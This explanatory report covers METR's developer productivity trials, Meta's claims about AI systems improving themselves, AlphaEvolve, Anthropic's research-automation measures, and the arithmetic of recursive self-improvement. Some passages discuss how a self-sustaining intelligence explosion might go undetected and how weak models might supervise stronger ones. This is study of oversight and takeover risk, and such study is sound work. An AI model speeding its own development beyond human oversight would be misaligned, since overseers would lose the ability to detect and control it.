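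Another objection is that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training in a 30-minute call and later sent some of them tips. Developers with and without previous Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI changed the result little. These findings suggest that a short learning period doesn't explain the slowdown, but a longer one might.

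Only two developers reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, too few to establish how much skilled users gain from AI. The first developer's tasks took about 25% less time with AI. AI slowed down the second, who had initially reported less experience and corrected the figure to more than 100 hours after METR published the paper online. With both included, the estimated effect for people with more than 50 hours is roughly zero.

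METR largely agrees that the projects were unusual. Becker and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out that AI speeds up most developers, and that people starting new projects or working in unfamiliar code might gain a lot. The tasks were also shorter than much of the developers' normal work and did not include design discussions or reviewing other people's code. The result is therefore compatible with the time saving in Google's trial.

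The trial is evidence against treating AI's share of code as a measure of speed. Developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though that increase could be due to chance. A company that counted only lines would have reported a gain, even though the tasks took longer.

The trial provides little evidence about later tools, since developers did most of the work in February and March 2025. METR warned at the time that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

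### The follow-up with 57 developers

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including some small or new ones. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, and METR again decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

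| Trial and group | Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both groups in the second trial took less time with AI, but both intervals include no change. The evidence that AI had become more helpful is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it saved time. The original group took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, while the developers who returned for the second trial took 0.82 times as long, a ratio 31% lower. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. This calculation is rough because only ten of the 16 developers returned, and they may have differed from the six who did not.

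METR called these results "speedups" of −18% and −4%, with a minus sign meaning less time. This wording probably caused confusion. A review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", apparently because it treats −18% as a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) responds to posts that made the opposite mistake and announced an 18% productivity boost. METR did not consider its data reliable enough to support any such claim.

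### Selection effects in the follow-up

METR distrusted the data mainly because more developers refused to take part, as they did not want to do half their work without AI. Developers who expected AI to save them a lot of time had the most to lose from random assignment, so the trial probably missed some of those who would have gained most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals, although the lower pay probably contributed.

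Developers who took part could also keep tasks out of the trial, and between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI cuts six of them to 95 minutes each and the other four, which suit it unusually well, to 40 minutes each.

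| Tasks in the trial | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1,000 minutes | 730 minutes | −27% |
| Six, after the developer withholds four | 600 minutes | 570 minutes | −5% |

In both cases, the coin toss gives a fair estimate for the tasks the developer submits, but it provides no information about the four left out. Including thousands of such developers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for the missing tasks.

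This bias depends on developers withholding tasks on which AI actually would have saved more time. In the first trial, developers misjudged AI's average effect, but they were better at judging which tasks it would help with. The follow-up data show a similar pattern. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI reduced completion time by 6% across all the tasks, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. METR is therefore probably right that the bias made AI look less useful than it was.

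The size of the bias is much harder to estimate. TFD, a blogger, assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as the highest estimates in the data. This raised the estimated saving from 6% to 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and did not offer the result as a best guess. But the true figure could be higher than 20%, because the missing tasks may have suited AI better than anything developers submitted. METR notes that refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

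Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. If developers mostly abandoned the hardest of these tasks, working without AI would look faster than it is, biasing the estimate in the same direction as withholding tasks.

Agents also made the time records less reliable. Suppose a task takes 45 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends ten minutes writing instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends ten minutes checking the result. The task took 33% longer if all 60 minutes count, but 56% less time if only the developer's 20 minutes of attention count. Several developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time when working this way. METR considered the problem less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks, but it will grow as people run more agents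 at once.

The first trial may have had a little of the same selection effect. No developer raised concerns about losing AI during recruitment, but one said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again because of it. AI tools were less central to most developers' work in early 2025, so the effect was probably smaller.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It based this partly on conversations with participants and called its trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

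### METR's other methods

METR considered several ways to repair the design, but some would replace one selection problem with another. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would leave less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part if they risked losing AI completely. Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade more developers to accept random assignment. Giving everyone the same task would prevent developers from choosing the work, but METR would learn less about their normal jobs.

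Researchers can use records of people's work with agents to estimate AI's effect without asking anyone to work without it. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. One reason to expect a lower gain is that people give agents work they would not otherwise have done.

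METR's latest experiment, published on 30 November 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

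Nobody in this pilot had to give up AI, so METR avoided the main reason for refusals in its previous trial. But because no group worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with using none. It also covers a single research task chosen by METR, while the developers in the earlier trials were doing work their own projects needed.

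## What Meta meant by AI systems improving themselves

On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "we have begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and said superintelligence was "now in sight". These statements open Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter that is mostly about what people should use superintelligence for. Zuckerberg did not name a system that had improved, give a measurement or cite a paper, so nobody outside Meta could check the claim from the letter alone.

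### The interview and the earnings call

Zuckerberg had used much the same words in an interview fifteen days before the letter. Lessin (2025), in *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook*, asked him why Meta had bought a large stake in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and was hiring so many AI researchers. He replied that Meta was starting to see "early glimpses of self-improvement with the models", and that this "means that" superintelligence was in sight. In the interview he gave self-improvement as the reason superintelligence was in sight, whereas the letter only states one after the other.

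Later in the interview, he said more specifically that Meta was already seeing glimpses of models, even ones built on Llama, autonomously improving the Facebook algorithm and some of Meta's other AI systems. Llama was Meta's family of language models, and the Facebook algorithm chooses which posts and videos each person sees.

Zuckerberg gave a fuller example on the day of the letter, according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). In his opening remarks he repeated the letter's claim almost word for word and defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". An analyst from Goldman Sachs then asked what he had learned in recent months that explained Meta's changes in hiring and computing power. Zuckerberg answered that teams inside the company had adapted Llama 4, then its newest language model, to "build autonomous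 AI agents that can help improve the Facebook algorithm" and raise "quality and engagement". He called this "a fairly profound thing", but said "it's happening in low volume right now" and that he wasn't sure it was "a major contributor to this quarter's earnings".

On the call he mentioned these agents as a sign that the most aggressive predictions about AI had been the most accurate, but he did not describe them as self-improvement. The interview connects them to the letter, because there he used the word "glimpses" for Llama-based models that improved the same algorithm. So the letter very probably referred to these agents, at least in part.

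Meta may have had other evidence. Zuckerberg mentioned "other AI systems across the company" without naming any, and he told another analyst that he didn't want to go into much detail about research on self-improvement. But if Llama had been making better versions of Llama, that would have been far more impressive to investors than a small contribution to Facebook's recommendations.

### How an agent improves a ranking system

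Llama and the Facebook algorithm are different kinds of AI. Llama produces text, including code, while the algorithm uses ranking models to predict how likely a person is to watch or respond to each post and to put the most promising posts first.

Engineers improve such models largely by trial and error. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) describe the usual procedure at Meta, where all three work. An engineer thinks of a change that might help, writes it in code and trains a model with it. The engineer then evaluates the model offline, typically by comparing its predictions with records of what people did. The last step is an online A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one.

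In a made-up example, an agent tests whether the ranking model gives too little weight to how long someone watched their last few videos. It adds this information to the model's inputs, trains a new version, finds that the predictions are slightly better and keeps the change. Facebook's recommendations improve, but the language model that runs the agent is as capable as before.

Zuckerberg did not say how much of this procedure his agents carried out. They may have run whole experiments or proposed changes that engineers then tested. His word "autonomous" partly supports Live Science's phrase "without human input", but an agent can run an experiment alone even when people choose its goal and decide whether to use the result.

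### Three meanings of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least three things. AI can improve another product, as Meta's agents did with the Facebook algorithm. It can improve the tools or code that people use to develop AI, for example by speeding up the software that trains language models. It can also build a more capable successor that then repeats the process, which is called recursive self-improvement.

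The differences matter most over several generations of models. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop each new language model. If its current model only improves recommendations, the next five models still take 60 months. If the company instead gets an AI tool that makes development 1.25 times as fast, each model takes 9.6 months and all five take 48. With recursive self-improvement, each model might help the company develop the next one 1.25 times as fast again. The five models would then take 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 and 3.9 months, about 32 in total.

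| What AI improves | Example | Time for five new models | What Zuckerberg offered in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another product | Agents adjust Facebook's recommendations | 60 months | An example without a measurement |
| The tools or code for developing AI | An agent speeds up training software | 48 months | A prediction that engineers would become much more productive |
| A more capable successor, which repeats the process | A model designs its replacement, which designs the next | 32 months | A research goal |

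Even recursive self-improvement could be slower than this, because Amdahl's law applies to experiments as well as to meetings and code review. If three of the original 12 months go to experiments that no model can shorten, the five models take 39 months instead of 32.

Meta's example belongs in the first row. A ranking model is AI, so Zuckerberg's sentence is accurate if it means that one of Meta's AI systems had improved another. But most readers would understand "improving themselves" differently. The ranking model can't write code or design anything, so the improvement stops there. Better recommendations may earn Meta more money for chips and researchers, but by that standard any profitable product would count as improving itself.

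On the same call, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said the company was also using Llama to process bug reports so that it could find and fix recurring problems sooner. She said reports about Facebook's feed and notifications had fallen by roughly 30% in the United States and Canada over ten months. She did not call this self-improvement, but, as in Zuckerberg's example, a language model was helping people fix a different system.

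### From the Facebook algorithm to superintelligence

Zuckerberg's best argument is that developing a language model requires many of the same skills as improving a ranking model. In both cases someone has to come up with a change, write the code, train a model, interpret the result and decide what to try next. An agent that can do this for ranking models might soon do some of it for language models. If so, a small result in 2025 could have been an early sign of something much more important, as "glimpses" suggests.

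He may also have had good reason to say "undeniable". Susan Li said Meta's ability to measure the returns on its "core AI", meaning recommendations and advertising, was "quite good". An A/B test with millions of users can reliably detect a tiny gain, so Meta could have been sure that its agents had improved the algorithm even if the gain was too small to affect its earnings noticeably.

To get from there to superintelligence, the agents' skills have to carry over to language-model research, and their work has to produce more capable models. Those models must then be better at developing their successors, and the gains must continue until AI surpasses people in every way. The Facebook example is modest evidence that some of the skills might carry over, but it provides no evidence for the later steps. It therefore can't support the inference introduced by "which means that" in the interview.

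Zuckerberg also gave a reason to doubt that the skills would carry over easily from recommendations to superintelligence research. He said Meta could productively have "many hundreds or thousands of people" working on recommendations and advertising, because they could test separate ideas without understanding the whole system. For leading research on superintelligence, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". An agent that tries one change after another is well suited to the work on recommendations, but success there is weaker evidence that it could do research that, in Zuckerberg's view, depends on understanding everything at once.

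Recommendations are also unusually easy to score. Meta can count how much people watch, click or search, and an agent can keep the changes that raise those counts. Developers of language models also have tests, but a model that scores higher may not be more useful or better at research.

The call contains more direct evidence that Meta had not achieved recursive self-improvement. When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked about technical obstacles, Zuckerberg called self-improvement "a very important area of research". He reasoned that an AI smarter than people could not learn only from people, so Meta would need to "develop a way for it to be able to improve itself".

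Another analyst asked how to tell whether Meta was on track. Zuckerberg said he would look at the quality of its staff and models, how fast its other AI systems were improving, and how much its leading models contributed to that improvement. He gave no figure for that contribution, which would have measured the effect in his own example. He said better recommendation systems had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% in the quarter. He did not credit the agents with these gains, and since they were working "in low volume", they probably contributed little.

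### The spending and the reactions

Zuckerberg made the claim while asking investors to accept a large increase in spending. Meta had just created Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined its existing AI teams with a new group working on its next models. Zuckerberg chose Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, to lead it. According to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June. When Lessin mentioned reports of pay packages worth $100 million or $200 million, Zuckerberg said that many of the details were inaccurate. But he argued that if Meta was going to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, it made sense to do "whatever it takes" to attract the best 50 or 70 researchers.

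Meta expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, about $30 billion more than the year before, and a similar increase in 2026. Susan Li told investors that generative AI would not be a meaningful source of revenue in either year. The case for spending so much on it therefore depended on what it would become, and evidence that it had begun to improve itself would have strengthened that case. In both the interview and the call, Zuckerberg brought up the progress in self-improvement when asked to explain Meta's hiring or strategy. Having to justify these decisions gave him a motive to make the agents sound important, although he didn't hide how little they were doing.

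It is hard to tell from Meta's share price whether investors believed Zuckerberg. The shares rose by about 10%, but the company had also earned $7.14 a share when analysts had expected $5.88, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Axios took him to mean that superintelligence was probably years away rather than quarters.

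Some of the scepticism was about Meta's plans for superintelligence more than its evidence. On the day of the letter, Goldman (2025) called Zuckerberg's pitch "underwhelming" in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*. The agents could have improved Facebook's recommendations even if the product was disappointing. Lessin's question about whether Meta had felt behind after Llama 4 was more relevant, since a company with weaker models seems less likely to be the first whose models improve themselves. Zuckerberg answered that the whole field kept moving faster than Meta expected.

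### Agents at Meta in 2026

Li and colleagues published the work closest to Zuckerberg's example in November 2026, sixteen months after the letter. Their agents work on large models that rank search results. Each agent writes a change, starts a training run, reads the offline evaluation and decides whether to keep the change. Engineers still set the objective, choose the direction of the agents' search and review the final model. In a large A/B test, the best model increased the number of searches by 0.23%.

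The result shows that agents at Meta can now do much of what Zuckerberg described, but people still make some of the most important decisions. The 0.23% increase in searches also gives an idea of the size of such gains, which can be valuable to a company as large as Meta. If agents found twelve improvements of that size, the number of searches would rise by 2.8%. But the language model behind the agents would not get better at finding improvements unless people replaced it with a newer one.

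Li and colleagues also wrote that it was "still unclear" whether agents could run this whole process in industrial systems rather than on benchmarks or small test problems. That is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg calling the improvement "undeniable" in July 2025. Both statements may be true, because Zuckerberg said only that agents could "help" improve the algorithm, and researchers often stress how little is known before presenting their own results. Still, if Meta's agents had already been improving Facebook's recommendations on their own in 2025, its engineers would have had less reason to call the question open in late 2026.

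Agents are doing similar work elsewhere. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes agents that improve video recommendations at YouTube, where their changes did better than most of the changes people had recently made. "Self-evolving" is close to "self-improvement", which is a natural name for such work in this field. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) explains why companies want these agents. A large advertising system can contain dozens of ranking models, and a senior engineer needs days to weeks to try out an idea on just one of them. An agent can repeat the work for each model. This may save a great deal of time, but a better advertising model, like a better Facebook algorithm, can't develop its own successor.

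There is also some evidence that AI is helping Meta develop AI, since coding agents helped with 93% of the company's code changes by September 2026. But that share does not measure how much AI sped up the development of a new model or improved its quality.

### Meta's new models and its later statements

Meta has since released much stronger models. In its third-quarter 2026 results, Meta (2026) announced that it had launched its personal agent Muse and the model Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". That description implies that Llama 4, the model behind the 2025 example, was not among the most capable models of its time.

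Muse Wonder would be evidence for Zuckerberg's claim if Meta's earlier models had done much of the work of creating it. But Meta had also replaced many of its researchers and bought far more computing power. *Muse Wonder*, Cheeky Pint's 2026 interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, describes a "complete talent reboot". Zuckerberg recalls that at the end of 2025 Meta was preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Its total costs in the third quarter were 68% higher than a year earlier. New staff and more chips could explain a better model without any self-improvement, and Meta does not seem to have published a comparison that separates AI's contribution from theirs.

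Zuckerberg has become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In 2025 he told Lessin that Meta wanted to focus on "especially the self-improvement loop". In a September 2026 post on X, he wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely was to use most computing power for "serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that Meta had committed itself to this (Zuckerberg, 2026). He wasn't calling for AI development to stop. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he thought competition would push companies to make their models safe. The commitment leaves Meta free to use a minority of its computing power for self-improvement, which could still be a very large amount.

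Zuckerberg's timetable has hardly changed. He told Lessin that nobody knew when superintelligence would be possible, but that Meta should act as if it would be ready in two to three years, meaning between July 2027 and July 2028. In August 2026, he wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that he expected people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years". Neither statement is precise enough to judge before 2028, and "in sight" has no deadline.

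Wang went further in November 2026, in a post on X that Lichtenberg quotes. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models were clearly going to be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". He was responding to an announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Other mathematicians had not yet read the proof when Lichtenberg's article appeared. Wang described automated AI research as still to come, and listed the obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Meta's agents for ranking models already do some of that experimentation, with engineers choosing what the agents look for.

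## Measured cases of AI speeding up AI development

Eleven weeks before Zuckerberg's letter about "glimpses", Google DeepMind published a much better documented example. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The paper explains which code the agent changed, what the new version was compared with and how much faster it ran. The agent's ideas came from Gemini models, so in a limited sense Gemini improved its own training.

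### How AlphaEvolve changes a program

AlphaEvolve improves programs by trial and selection. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and writes an evaluation function, which is code that scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt with other versions and their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro then generate edits. Flash is faster and supplies more ideas, while Pro occasionally supplies better ones. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new version and stores it with its score. High-scoring versions become starting points for later rounds, but the database also keeps some variety so the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

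Bad suggestions do little harm in AlphaEvolve because they score poorly. But the system can only work on problems where a computer can score the solutions, and people still decide what to improve and what counts as better.

Google used AlphaEvolve to try to speed up matrix multiplication, the multiplication of large grids of numbers, in Gemini's training. A small program called a kernel splits each multiplication into tiles that suit the chip. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and on the hardware, and Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule and timed each candidate on Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues collected grid shapes from people who used the kernel, let AlphaEvolve optimise for half of them, and tested the result on the other half to check that the rule also worked on shapes AlphaEvolve had not seen.

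AlphaEvolve's new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule had, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. The difference is another case of Amdahl's law. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of all training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training before the change. Even eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

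Google put the rule into use, which is better evidence than a laboratory result, but the company measured both percentages itself. The engineering time saved is harder to measure. According to the paper, AlphaEvolve replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) described the time replaced as "weeks of expert effort".

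Such claims need a comparison with what would have happened anyway. In another result from the paper, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. But conventional design software, which Google runs later in the process, also found the same improvement independently. Finding it earlier may have been useful, but the finished chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

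*KernelEvolve* (2025), a later paper from Meta, describes an agent that writes kernels for the AI chips the company uses. Its kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads, and development took hours instead of weeks. Like AlphaEvolve's 23%, these are gains for individual kernels, not for a whole system.

### Altman's "larval version"

In June 2025, a month after the AlphaEvolve paper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that existing tools would help people make scientific discoveries and create better AI systems. He acknowledged that this was different from an AI system "completely autonomously updating its own code", but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) took him to mean that researchers were using AI to develop more capable AI. In that sense, the claim was true, and AlphaEvolve is an example.

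Altman's evidence was weaker than Google's. He said scientists had told him they were "two or three times more productive" than before AI, but he did not name them or say how they knew. METR's trial with open-source developers, which was then ending, soon showed that such impressions can be very wrong.

The word "larval" also suggests that the process will grow into its full form unless something stops it. Whether it grows depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next.

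### The arithmetic of a self-improving loop

Imagine that AI makes AI development 1% more productive, and that every gain of 1% leads to a further gain of *k*%. The first gain then leads to one of *k*%, which leads to one of *k*²%, and so on. If *S* is the total in percent, everything after the first 1% is *k* times the whole series, so *S* = 1 + *kS*. When *k* is below 1, this gives

*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

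When *k* is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The formula adds percentages instead of compounding them, which makes little difference while the total is small.

| *k* | Total gain after 5 rounds | Total gain after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | None |
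| 1.1 | 6.1% | 57% | None |

With *k* at 0.5, AI helps to improve AI in every round, but each round adds half as much as the one before. All the later rounds together therefore add no more than the first, and the improvement never accelerates.

AlphaEvolve's 1% is the first term of the series, and *k* can't be estimated from it alone. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with more capable language models, which is some reason to think that *k* was above zero. But the models they compared differed far more than two versions of Gemini would if one had 1% more training. For the loop to sustain itself through this route alone, that small difference would have to help AlphaEvolve find another 1% that it would otherwise have missed, after the obvious gains from the same kernel had already been made. AlphaEvolve could contribute more by freeing engineers for other research, but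 nobody has published an estimate of *k* for that either.

In practice, *k* falls as developers use up the easy improvements and may rise when a new model can do work that its predecessor could not. The length of each round also matters, since a loop with *k* above 1 would still be slow if every round took two years.

The table also shows that a self-sustaining loop would be hard to recognise early. After five rounds, the totals are 4.1% for *k* = 0.9 and 6.1% for *k* = 1.1, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that the public evidence consists almost entirely of patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

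### Anthropic's test with training code

Anthropic released some of that evidence in its June 2026 report. It gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

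If the original code took an hour to run, it would take 20 minutes after Opus 4's changes, 15 after the researcher's and a little over one after Mythos Preview's. The test shows a large improvement in one skill that AI developers need, but not that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and considers the comparison between models more informative. Experts had already spent months working on Google's kernel, so AlphaEvolve's 23% may have been harder to achieve.

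The comparison with people is also limited because Anthropic gives no figure for how far a researcher would get in a week. Someone who reaches a fourfold improvement in a working day might get much further with a full week.

### Choosing the next step in research

Optimising code is easier to automate than deciding what to investigate, because the goal is already set. Anthropic tested how well Claude models decide what to investigate, using records of its researchers working with Claude from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, for instance while investigating why a training run kept crashing. The models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

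It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With only 129 moments, chance could account for much of the change. If the two results were independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 13-point rise would run from 1 to 25 points, but both models faced the same moments, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat different.

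Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Some of the suggestions in the other 80% may have been equally good rather than worse.

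Both results are needed to estimate how Claude would do in ordinary research. If researchers make a poor choice in a fraction *b* of their decisions, and the two sets of moments are typical, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion in

0.64*b* + 0.20(1 − *b*)

of all cases. With one poor decision in ten, that is 24%. The figure passes 50% only if researchers choose badly more than two thirds of the time. Even so, a model that usually offers something worse could still be valuable to a researcher who is stuck and can recognise a good suggestion.

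### A research project run by agents

Anthropic's report also describes a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, in which Claude designed every experiment. The weak supervisor's own performance set a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set a ceiling. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97%.

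The agents worked for 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a normal week. They used around $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour, which a company could easily afford. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and one that works only on small models would do little to improve the next Claude.

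Anthropic said in the same report that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, though it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals, but Anthropic argued that this might matter less than it seems because AI advances mainly through steady work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If choosing directions took only 5% of researchers' time and Claude did the rest instantly, they could direct 20 times as much work. Progress would be less than 20 times as fast, because experiments would still need computing time, and a badly chosen experiment would use as much as a good one.

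### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which it calls an R&D automation index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that had earlier listed more than sixty tasks in AI development and rated how automated each one was. The scale runs from 0, where AI takes no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from internal records of its work in July, including chat messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how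 people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

The 26% figure in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, depends heavily on what counts as leading. One copy of Claude graded work that other copies did, so the grades may reflect a shared bias. But a constant bias probably would not raise the figure from less than 1% to 26% in six months, so most of the rise is likely real. The list of tasks came from July, however, and may describe February's work less well.

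This index, like the share of code that AI writes, does not measure speed. At Google, a high share of AI-written code still involves a lot of human work. *递归自我改进* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese survey of research on recursive self-improvement, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of pull requests involve very little human interaction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

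The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's data on computing, staffing, AI use and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

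Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to Claude, mostly to analyse data. The main published measurement is the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, earlier pace = 1 |
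|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The result for all developers is lower, which is a reason for caution. METR suggests that Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's conclusion also relies on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

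As with Meta's new model, more staff or more chips could also explain faster progress, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI's additional help adds 0.8. Without that help the pace would be 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast with it. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3 for the new pace, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude in the comparison period, so the gain over having no AI could be larger.

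*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and models may be improving more slowly at open-ended work. Some of the coverage omitted this limitation. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which sounds like a claim about the whole process.

Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic dictated the result, but other researchers cannot check whether they would interpret the hidden data the same way.

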